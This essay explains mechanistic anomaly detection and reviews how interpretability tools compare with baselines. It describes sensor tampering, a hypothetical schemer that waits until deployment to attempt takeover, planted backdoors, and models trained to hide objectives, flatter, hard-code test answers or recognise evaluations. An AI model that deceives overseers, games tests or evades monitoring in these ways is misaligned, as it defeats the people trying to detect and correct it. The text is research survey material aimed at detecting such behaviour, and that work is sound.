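# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a test for interpretability research, and why progress on it is hard to measure

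## What mechanistic anomaly detection asks for

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the task of noticing when a neural network produces an output through an unusual internal process, even if the input and output both look normal. Drawing on joint work with Mark Xu, Paul Christiano described the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC works mostly on the theory of how to keep advanced AI systems doing what their operators want.

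A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. As the network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the network can read every activation, but working out what they mean is the task of interpretability research. "Mechanism" here means the internal computation that leads the network to an output. An image classifier can reach the same answer, "airplane", by different mechanisms. It may respond to the features of an airplane, or it may follow a rule, planted by someone during training, that any picture containing a small checkerboard counts as an airplane. "Mechanism" has no agreed formal definition, and Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*,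 say that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from an earlier ARC report, from 2021, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it internally represents as true rather than what it predicts a human would think. A passage quoted in *Core assumptions of ELK* describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from theft. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show after a sequence of actions, and a planning algorithm searches for sequences whose predicted pictures look good.

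Some of those sequences keep the diamond in the vault. Others let a robber take it and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, but a model that gets it right in both has presumably computed internally whether there is a screen in front of the camera.

ARC proposed an indirect way to detect the difference. Researchers first collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there every time. They then explain, from the model's weights and the nature of these inputs, why the model predicts a diamond on camera. This explanation gives the "normal reason" for the prediction. When the model predicts a diamond on camera for a new plan, they check whether the normal reason still accounts for the prediction.

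Christiano applies this to a heist in which a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but in the heist the arrangement was not stable. Even a replica exact down to the atom would fail the test. Atoms in a diamond ordinarily stay put because small disturbances cannot shift them, whereas the swap was an enormous disturbance engineered to leave no trace. If the diamond still appeared on camera for the normal reason, Christiano thinks it plausible to define that as the robber not having stolen it.

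### The setup

In ARC's abstract version, a function f maps inputs to real numbers by running the model and measuring some property of the output, such as whether the predicted picture shows the diamond. On a trusted set D, the value of f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x\*, the question is how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much from new ones.

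*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines the task as making a decision rather than measuring a quantity. A defender receives a trained network, knows nothing about how it was produced, and has a trusted set on which the network behaves normally. For each test input, the defender must decide whether the output arose from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it.

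The test inputs are untrusted, meaning that any of them may be normal or anomalous. The defender may have many of them while building the detector, but no labels showing which are which. With labels, this would be an ordinary supervised learning problem, as Jenner and colleagues observe. Without them, the defender has to define "normal" from the trusted set alone, so how that set is obtained matters a good deal. For the vault, it might consist of days on which a human operated the building. In other settings, the defender may only be able to guarantee that anomalies make up no more than some small fraction ε of the set.

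*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example small enough to count exactly. A circuit C takes three positive integers a, b and c, and accepts (outputs 1) if max(a, b) = max(b, c). If each number is drawn independently and uniformly from 1 to 100, there are a million equally likely inputs. When b is at least as large as a and c, both maxima equal b and the circuit accepts. For each b there are b² ways to choose the other two, so this happens for 1² + 2² + … + 100² = 338,350 inputs. The circuit also accepts when a and c are equal and both exceed b, which adds one input for each pair of different numbers, or 4,950.

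| Condition | Inputs | Example (a, b, c) | The two maxima | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b at least as large as a and c | 338,350 | (20, 70, 50) | 70 and 70 | 1 |
| a = c, both larger than b | 4,950 | (70, 30, 70) | 70 and 70 | 1 |
| everything else | 656,700 | (70, 30, 50) | 70 and 50 | 0 |

The rare reason accounts for about 1.4% of acceptances. MAD asks for a detector that lets (20, 70, 50) pass and flags (70, 30, 70), when its designer has seen only accepted triples of the usual kind. (Someone has to curate that set: a thousand accepted triples drawn at random would contain about fourteen of the rare kind.)

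Neyman distinguishes normal from anomalous acceptances by imagining an algorithm that estimates the circuit's output from arguments people give it. If the algorithm has only the short proof that C accepts whenever b is at least as large as a and c, it should be certain that C accepts (20, 70, 50). It should put the chance of acceptance on (70, 30, 70) near zero, because the proof does not mention a = c. C still accepts that input, and an acceptance that the known argument fails to predict counts as an anomaly. The algorithm is hypothetical, and for a real network somebody would also have to find the arguments.

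### Neighbouring problems

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for things that are odd in themselves. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu compared it to a factory that measures its widgets and refuses to sell any that are several standard deviations from the average. This kind of check would reveal little in Neyman's circuit, because the input (70, 30, 70) is exactly as probable as any other of the million possible inputs, and the output is 1 a third of the time.

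An unusual input also doesn't have to involve an unusual mechanism. Xu gives the example of a network that has learned to add and then receives numbers larger than any in its training. If it adds them with the same algorithm as before, the detector should not flag them. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan on Alek Westover's website, points out that a great many inputs in deployment differ somewhat from the training inputs, so a method that treats them all as suspicious does not solve the problem.

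Checking for bad outputs doesn't work either, at least in cases like the vault that motivate the task, because the picture looks fine. MAD tests the mechanism instead, so it doesn't flag a wrong answer that a network gives by its normal mechanism because it lacks the relevant information. It can also flag harmless behaviour that the network produces in a novel way. Its proponents hope that the anomalies include all the harmful outputs that no one can recognise as harmful, and that there are few enough anomalies to investigate.

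A closer relative is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a model is lying. Probes are a reasonable tool if researchers have labelled examples of both lies and honest answers. But if the training examples never include the second mechanism, *MAD Agenda* points out, there is no reason to expect the probe to respond correctly when that mechanism first appears. In one of ARC's test cases, a language model writes that a character in a story screams, either because it represents the character as scared or because it represents the character as excited. A probe trained on labelled cases of each has a fair chance of separating them. In MAD, the training cases include only scared characters, and the detector must flag the first excited one.

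### Detection without understanding

"Mechanistic" describes the anomaly and does not restrict how anyone detects it. Keenan and colleagues, for example, nudge the network's parameters many times and check whether its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted ones, without examining activations. Nobody has to understand the mechanism either, and a toy version of the vault model shows why.

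Suppose the model has three nodes, one for "the diamond is safe", one for "the diamond is gone and a screen hides this", and one for "the diamond is gone and the camera shows it". A fourth node, "diamond on camera", switches on if either of the first two is on. A researcher studies the model only on trusted inputs, where no one ever tampers. She finds that the "diamond is safe" node switches on the "diamond on camera" node. She also notices other parts of the model that never seem to do anything, and doesn't investigate them. Her explanation is plainly incomplete as a general account of the model.

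Now the model receives a plan with a screen. The camera node is on and the safe node is off. Nothing in her account could have switched the camera node on, so she knows that some part of the model she did not study has had a decisive effect. She can raise the alarm even if she never thought of screens. She could also erase the labels, leaving only a diagram in which node 1 switches on node 4, and the alarm would go off in exactly the same cases. The detector therefore needs only a piece of the wiring and a check that the values in it follow from one another.

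*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar view, that deep descriptions of what each mechanism does may be unnecessary as long as anomalies can be detected. But it adds that this requires dividing a network into individual mechanisms with some confidence, and current decomposition methods identify which learned features are active on an input, not which mechanisms are.

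The toy model also makes the problem easier by including a node that tracks the diamond. A real network that learned only to predict pictures might have nothing inside it that depends on the diamond itself rather than on how the diamond looks. The wiring that explains the trusted inputs would then explain the tampered ones just as well, so the detector would raise no alarm. Detecting tampering in such a network would require something more, and human understanding of the features is one candidate.

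### Tampering and treachery

Jenner and colleagues name two central uses for mechanistic anomaly detection. One is detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the observations look good when the underlying situation is not good, as in the vault example. The other is detecting a treacherous turn, in which a model performs well during training because that serves some aim of its own, then defects once it could succeed. The AI safety literature calls such a model deceptively aligned, or a schemer.

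Xu and Filan worked through the example of a simple schemer, a model that checks each day whether the date is earlier than day 50. It behaves well if so and tries to take over otherwise. Training runs to day 40 and deployment to day 60, so testing doesn't reveal the takeover attempt. Because the model has a branch for doing harm, an explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check came out true every time. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies, and a detector can flag this without any information about what the other branch does.

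One worry is that a schemer behaves well and later betrays its developers for the same reason: each was the best way to pursue its goal at the time. If "mechanism" is defined that broadly, a treacherous turn doesn't count as an anomaly. The explanation therefore has to be detailed enough to cover why this particular output serves the goal now. But more detail can cause false alarms, as Xu conceded in the same conversation. If every quantity that stayed constant in training counts as part of the mechanism, a model that only saw dates before 2024 will be flagged as anomalous on 1 January 2024.

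After an alarm, ARC envisages shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but admits that this may be inadequate if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can supervise the case properly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) have a more modest aim, which is to flag suspicious training signals so that people can investigate or discard them.

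### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

How serious the New Year's Day problem is depends on where the new inputs come from, so Xu divides the task in two. One part is in-distribution detection, where trusted and untrusted inputs come from the same source and the danger is a model that defects very rarely, say once in a billion cases. Here he is willing to flag any new mechanism. If a mechanism never appeared in a million trusted samples, its rate is unlikely to be much above one in a million, so flagging it causes few false alarms, and more trusted data reduces them further.

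This argument is incomplete because the bound applies to each mechanism separately, and a model may have many. ARC considers a model whose behaviour rests on a billion equally important factors. A million samples would leave at least 99.9% of those unseen, and nearly every new input would trigger the alarm. Filan raised a related difficulty, in which an AI journalist has to cover a coup unlike anything in its data. Xu replied that a competent model handles new events with forms of reasoning it has used many times before, and that "mechanism" should refer to these. That seems right as an aim, but it makes the low rate of false alarms depend on defining mechanisms at the right level of generality.

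Off-distribution detection is harder because some new inputs should count as normal even though they are unlike anything in the trusted set. ARC lists three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robberies, the clever defence is as novel as the tampering, and a sensitive detector will flag both as anomalous. This is tolerable if it is acceptable to send every unfamiliar case for human review, but it defeats the purpose of an AI system meant to come up with defences no one had thought of.

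The proposed remedy relies on a second sensor. Say the diamond is present in half the trusted cases, and a camera and a scale each report whether it is there. If the two reports were independent, both would be positive a quarter of the time. Instead, both are positive half the time, because the diamond causes both. The detector can then check whether the agreement on a new input runs through that common cause, without considering how the diamond got there. A successful defence of the diamond passes this test, but tampering with the camera and the scale separately does not. In Xu's words, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but be there "for any reason". Whether the idea works depends on what form the explanations take, and ARC had mostly set it aside until that was clearer.

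### A simple detector, and how to score one

None of these difficulties prevents anyone from building a crude detector today. Run the network on the trusted set, record a vector of activations for each input, and fit a Gaussian (a multivariate bell curve) with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then score a new input with activation vector x by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted cases:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

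With a single activation, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for how they vary together, so a combination of individually ordinary values can score high. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied this distance to the outputs of probes at every layer instead of to raw activations. The test was deliberately off-distribution, with easy questions as the trusted examples and hard questions as the normal and anomalous cases to be told apart.

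To test a detector, researchers build tasks in which they know which cases are anomalous, and withhold the labels from the detector. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. If three anomalies score 9, 5 and 2, and three normal cases score 4, 3 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one, and its value determines how many normal cases get flagged.

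Neyman's circuit is a good test of the Gaussian detector. If we fit the detector to all 338,350 usual acceptances and record only the two maxima, it cannot distinguish the usual triple (20, 70, 50) from the rare triple (70, 30, 70), because both produce 70 and 70. If we record a, b and c instead, the usual triple scores 1.0 and the rare one 4.1. But the score measures how far a triple lies from the typical trusted triple, not why the circuit accepts it. For example, (1, 1, 1), which the circuit accepts for the usual reason, scores 3.8, while (100, 99, 100), which it accepts for the rare reason, scores 3.4.

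## Why interpretability is judged by downstream tasks, and how it has fared against baselines

We can show where the Gaussian detector goes wrong on Neyman's circuit just by counting, but interpretability research often has no such check. It typically produces an explanation, for instance that an image classifier recognises birds by their beaks, and people tend to accept the explanation if it makes sense to them, even though it may be wrong.

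Samuel Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of saliency maps in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, which is based on a talk from August 2024. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. For a picture of a bird, the map highlighted the silhouette, the eye and the beak. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the maps looked just as good. The technique was apparently working as a simple edge detector.

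Researchers now know to try a random network as a control, but they came up with it after the fact and for one kind of claim. New kinds of claims don't yet have their own controls. Marks therefore wants researchers to test their insights by using them for a task, since an illusory insight should fail once somebody relies on it. The task's goal should not refer to interpretability. "Make the model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit for this behaviour" does not, because only an interpretability method could achieve it. The method should then beat the best alternatives in what Marks calls a fair fight, where all of them use the same data and have the same access to the model. In the honesty case, the alternatives include telling the model to be honest, showing it a few examples, and fine-tuning it on the honesty data.

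A practical task also guards against findings that are true but don't matter much. Marks, who says he knows nothing about neuroscience, compares interpretability to the search for a truth serum. Neuroscientists have presumably made some progress towards one, but as far as he knows, nothing they have produced works better than alcohol.

Most of the comparisons so far involve sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates a vector of activations x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

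x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Only a few of the weights f are nonzero on any given input. Researchers hope that each direction d, or "feature", corresponds to a concept, and they usually guess the concept by reading the texts on which its weight is highest. SAEs learn to reconstruct activations accurately from few features, but this doesn't guarantee that they find the features the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on synthetic data built from features they had chosen. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

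### Anomaly detection as a yardstick

In a 2023 interview on the AXRP podcast, Stephen Casper said that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding. He wanted more engineering applications, partly because they would show whether the field was making progress. Christiano had already proposed some specific tasks, and in ARC's 2022 account of MAD he wrote that they would probably be most useful for telling whether interpretability researchers were making progress.

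One downstream task is to detect when a backdoor is being used. Someone trains a model f on a clean dataset D, and also trains it to output large numbers on a second dataset D\*. The detector receives an input on which f is large and must decide whether the backdoor is responsible. The two possible causes involve different mechanisms, the experimenter knows which is which, and the test can be run on even a tiny model. The task is harder if the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. Christiano thought that if defenders reliably won under this rule, it would be meaningful evidence that we can tell mechanisms apart.

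Christiano also wanted tests on mechanisms that nobody had planted. A character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the language model lacks the information to answer it, or because the model represents the character as ignorant or lying. Given many examples in which the model lacks the information, a detector should flag the first case in which only the character is ignorant. Christiano thought interpretability would be more likely to help with the vault problem and with deceptive models if it could pass such tests.

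Jenner and colleagues expected that any useful interpretability method would solve the MAD tasks of the near future "quite easily". Even a good method might fail to find the trigger of an unknown backdoor, because the space of possible triggers is enormous. In MAD, the detector is given the triggering input, so failure is informative. They also suggested measuring what an SAE contributes by fitting the same anomaly detector to the raw activations and to the SAE's feature weights, then comparing the scores. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether the features are interpretable.

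We learn less from success, because a detector can work without anyone understanding the mechanism, as in the toy model of the vault. Jenner and colleagues accept this, noting that sparse features are easier for a person to read but that readability does not count towards the score on a MAD benchmark. They also expected the simple baselines to be stronger than existing interpretability techniques, and saw a significant risk that researchers would tune their methods to imperfect benchmarks.

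A detection score is evidence for an interpretability method only to the extent that it exceeds what cruder methods achieve. Even a method as crude as fine-tuning a model on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, though it doesn't require telling two mechanisms apart. On language models trained to answer in two ways, detectors that used estimates of each component's contribution to the output failed to beat detectors that used plain activations. However, most comparisons between interpretability tools and baselines have used tasks other than MAD.

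### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, tested them on recognising requests with harmful intent. Some of these requests used jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse. An ordinary linear probe can draw on every activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. The team thought a probe limited to a few SAE features would capture only the important concepts, and would therefore cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

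The probes used activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, and 4,046 training examples. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 examples from other datasets. Its jailbreaks were absent from the training data, as were some of its harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about twenty features fit it and did well on new in-distribution examples, but did distinctly worse out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations,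 its score fell by 0.002 in distribution and by 0.048 out of distribution.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. Removing such differences probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit of SAEs.

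The result is harder to interpret. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have a small set of features that captures it. Or the SAEs may have missed some of the relevant features. They may also have represented the accidental differences as neatly as the real ones, so that restricting the probe to a few features would not favor the real ones. Smith and colleagues admitted that in hindsight they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won. I therefore don't think the experiment refutes SAEs, though it does refute a prediction their proponents had made. The team gave more weight to the accumulation of such results, reasoning that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat baselines. It gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

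Kantamneni and Engels (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested probes on 113 datasets, under conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage: scarce data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test inputs. Averaged over datasets, probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, so Kantamneni and Engels also tested them in ensembles with other kinds of probe. Adding them brought no consistent improvement over ensembles of baselines alone.

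*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers were repeatedly fooled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. For example, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when the probe used each feature's highest value in the prompt. Kantamneni and Engels found that this method could beat a probe that uses a single position, but did not systematically beat probes that use attention to combine information from the whole prompt.

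SAEs have also lost to baselines at steering, which means changing a model's activations while it is writing so that it says more about some concept. On AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, prompting worked best and SAEs were not competitive. There are a few exceptions to the general pattern. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues got better classifiers for personal information with SAEs, though not on English-only data.

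### When behaviour cannot settle the question

Marks's rule of thumb in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* would predict most of these defeats. He argues that standard machine learning is very good at producing a model that behaves as desired, given data and some judgement of the model's outputs. If a problem is easy to see in the outputs, people can usually train it away, and interpretability is unlikely to do better. Interpretability has better prospects when people can't get the data or judge the outputs.

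Suppose all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from hospital A, and all the healthy ones from hospital B. A classifier trained on these images may learn to recognise the hospital. More data would help, but getting it might require moving sick patients between hospitals.

Marks turns this into a precise problem about two classifiers, A and B, that are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs D, meaning that A(x) = B(x) for every x in D. One performs the intended task and the other performs a different task. The researcher may run both classifiers on inputs from D and inspect their activations, and must say which one is doing the intended task. Tests that depend only on the outputs on D, such as accuracy, give the same result for both classifiers. In an easier version, the researcher also gets inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but isn't told which classifier is right.

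Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats evaluating language models as a similar problem. If a model can tell when someone is testing it, two quite different hypotheses about its underlying aims may imply exactly the same distribution of test results, in which case more tests of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

Marks and his coauthors tackled a simple case in 2024 with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using professional biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They kept a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, for the final test. The classifier had mostly learned gender, since its answers on the balanced set matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62% of the time.

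SHIFT is supposed to find and fix this without the balanced set. Marks and his coauthors trained SAEs on the language model and selected the 67 features they estimated contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous biographies. They judged that 55 of these were related to gender, based on the texts on which each feature was active and the words it promoted. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy for profession on the balanced set to 89%. When they also retrained the final layer on the same ambiguous biographies, accuracy rose to 93%, as good as a classifier trained directly on balanced data.

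Marks later learned that a simpler method does about as well as SHIFT, which had looked like a clear win for interpretability. The simpler method is to delete all the gendered words from the biographies and train an ordinary classifier on what is left. Deleting words might not work on other tasks, but Marks points out that SHIFT might not either. He will worry that SHIFT is only "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task on which it succeeds and deletion fails.

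He also concedes that anyone allowed to write some fictional biographies of male nurses would beat SHIFT. I think this is the central problem. Behaviour would distinguish the two classifiers if someone could produce an input that they classify differently, and with the biographies, only the rules prevent that. A sceptic can argue that in more serious cases, too, the effort that goes into interpretability could go into creating the missing data. Marks's best answer is a schemer that waits for near-unfakeable evidence that a catastrophic action would succeed, since any test scenario its developers construct may contain some sign that the opportunity isn't real.

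In other cases the inputs are available, but we can't reliably judge the answers. One classifier might detect whether a statement is true, and another whether clever people would believe it. They disagree on many statements, but by assumption we can't tell which is right. Marks expects SHIFT to fail here. Anyone could see which features were about gender in the biographies, but a researcher who looked inside these classifiers might find features for "true" and "true according to humans" and be unable to tell which was which.

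MAD would not have caught the gender classifier. The classifier relies on gender for a biography of a male nurse, just as it did for the trusted biographies, so its mechanism is normal and the detector should not flag it. Marks's problem is to find out whether the normal mechanism is the intended one, whereas MAD assumes it is acceptable. However, a MAD detector has access to the new input, and the researcher in the harder version of Marks's problem does not.

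### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Their model put chocolate in recipes and wrote Python variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid. Both quirks served a single objective, which was to score well with reward models, the automated graders used in training. The model's training had taught it that reward models give such quirks higher scores, and also never to admit that it was pursuing those scores.

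Three of the four teams found the objective. SAEs helped, because features related to reward model biases were active when the model showed its quirks. But Marks himself says that some behavioural techniques also worked well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2025) adds that the auditors had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

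Human auditors can't repeat an audit without remembering their first attempt. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They built 56 models from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with a model, used one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

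| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI generates many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many conversations and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
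| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. The five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, these five tools lowered the average success rate by three to four points.

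SAEs helped the agent investigate a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but less than the best baseline did. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, where features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Two of the tools that work without activations succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. A paper that compared SAEs only with having no tool would have sounded much more encouraging. In another model, which cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests, the SAE found features for competitive programming, but the agent still tended to ask generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

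*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of auditing studies, which is that if a model will describe its own hidden rule when asked, a tool may seem useful only because it leads the auditor to ask better questions. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain the rule correctly, a third learned to give a confident but false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted the model's other decisions.

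They also derived a limit on how much a tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's own explanation, and W the tool's output. Then the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the mutual information, the amount that W tells us about Y when we already know D, V and X. If W adds 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If W only repeats what is already in the transcript, it cannot rise at all, however impressive the tool's output looks.

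When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they didn't, gradient-based methods, which measure how much a small change in each piece of information would change the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. SAEs and circuit tracing, which tries to map the paths by which features influence the output, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these tools mostly detected what information the model had received, not which parts of it the hidden rule used, so their findings were true but didn't help predict the model's decisions.

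All of these studies planted the behaviours they were looking for, and the method of planting seems to matter a lot. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) measured how easily four white-box techniques could uncover planted behaviours and found that this depended strongly on how the models had been trained. It also suggests that tests on models with narrowly planted behaviours overstate how well interpretability methods work.

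Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, because the original names had misled the model. After collecting thousands of such cases, they gave a second AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. They had already run the edits, so they knew the answers.

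Some agents could also use an SAE or one of two newer tools, in which a trained language model describes activations in words or answers questions about them. None of the tools improved the predictions, even after Karvonen and colleagues tried agents from three companies, adjusted the settings, and had another AI optimise the prompts overnight. The descriptions generally mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. For one of the newer tools, the descriptions explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Marks is a coauthor of both this paper and *AuditBench*, so these disappointing results come partly from a proponent of practical interpretability.

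The agents were not allowed to intervene on activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict, so the result doesn't cover steering or other interventions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes a heavier intervention, which fine-tunes a limited set of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and uses the way the model learns as evidence that it was hiding that behaviour. The auditor needs examples of the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The paper presents the method as a proof of concept and gives no error rates.

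### Pragmatists and their critics

By the end of 2025, results like these had led to an open dispute about how to do interpretability research. Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They now recommend choosing a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then a "proxy task" on current models to measure progress towards it. They also suggest trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading what the model writes while it reasons.

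They cite their own work on SAEs as a warning. They had judged SAEs by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features, and could not say what a lower but non-zero error meant for anything they cared about. They think they learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks.

They contrast this with an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests but had become good at recognising them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being evaluated, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the research that had gone into them.

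Lindsey is more cautious about proxy tasks. He finds them useful for checking an insight at the end, but not especially helpful along the way, and his team often begins by playing around with a model to see what happens. The audit illustrates why he is cautious: the team could reasonably try to make the model stop noticing tests, but searching for the intervention that produced the most misbehaviour could have created the misbehaviour it was looking for.

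Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger shows at once how many assumptions were wrong. He also argues that knowing why a safety method works gives us a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may differ a great deal from today's.

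Gao would test an explanation by replacing a network's activations with the values the explanation predicts and measuring how much worse the network performs. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now. He still sees progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. His group can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the group did this by training new models to be easy to interpret, not by explaining existing ones.

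One critic replied that full understanding is unattainable because an AI system has absorbed so much of the world's detail. To answer even one question about the system with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. A supporter of Gao's pointed out that simple detectors are limited too, because training a model against a detector encourages the model to hide what the detector looks for. If developers understood the cause of the problem, they might be able to correct that instead.

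Other critics think the pragmatists' standards will make the field worse. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability only by whether it beats simpler methods, which avoid some of its drawbacks, the work that survives will be whatever passes that test, whether or not it leads to understanding. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks the record is better than people assume. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising a network to design a state-of-the-art image classifier.

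Nanda and colleagues offer a partial answer: a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model behaves in some way can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the behaviour, then test the prediction. They also acknowledge the danger of optimising for the score. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception altogether. I think this worry is especially serious for MAD, because a detector can score well by picking up any difference between the normal and anomalous cases, even one unrelated to mechanisms.

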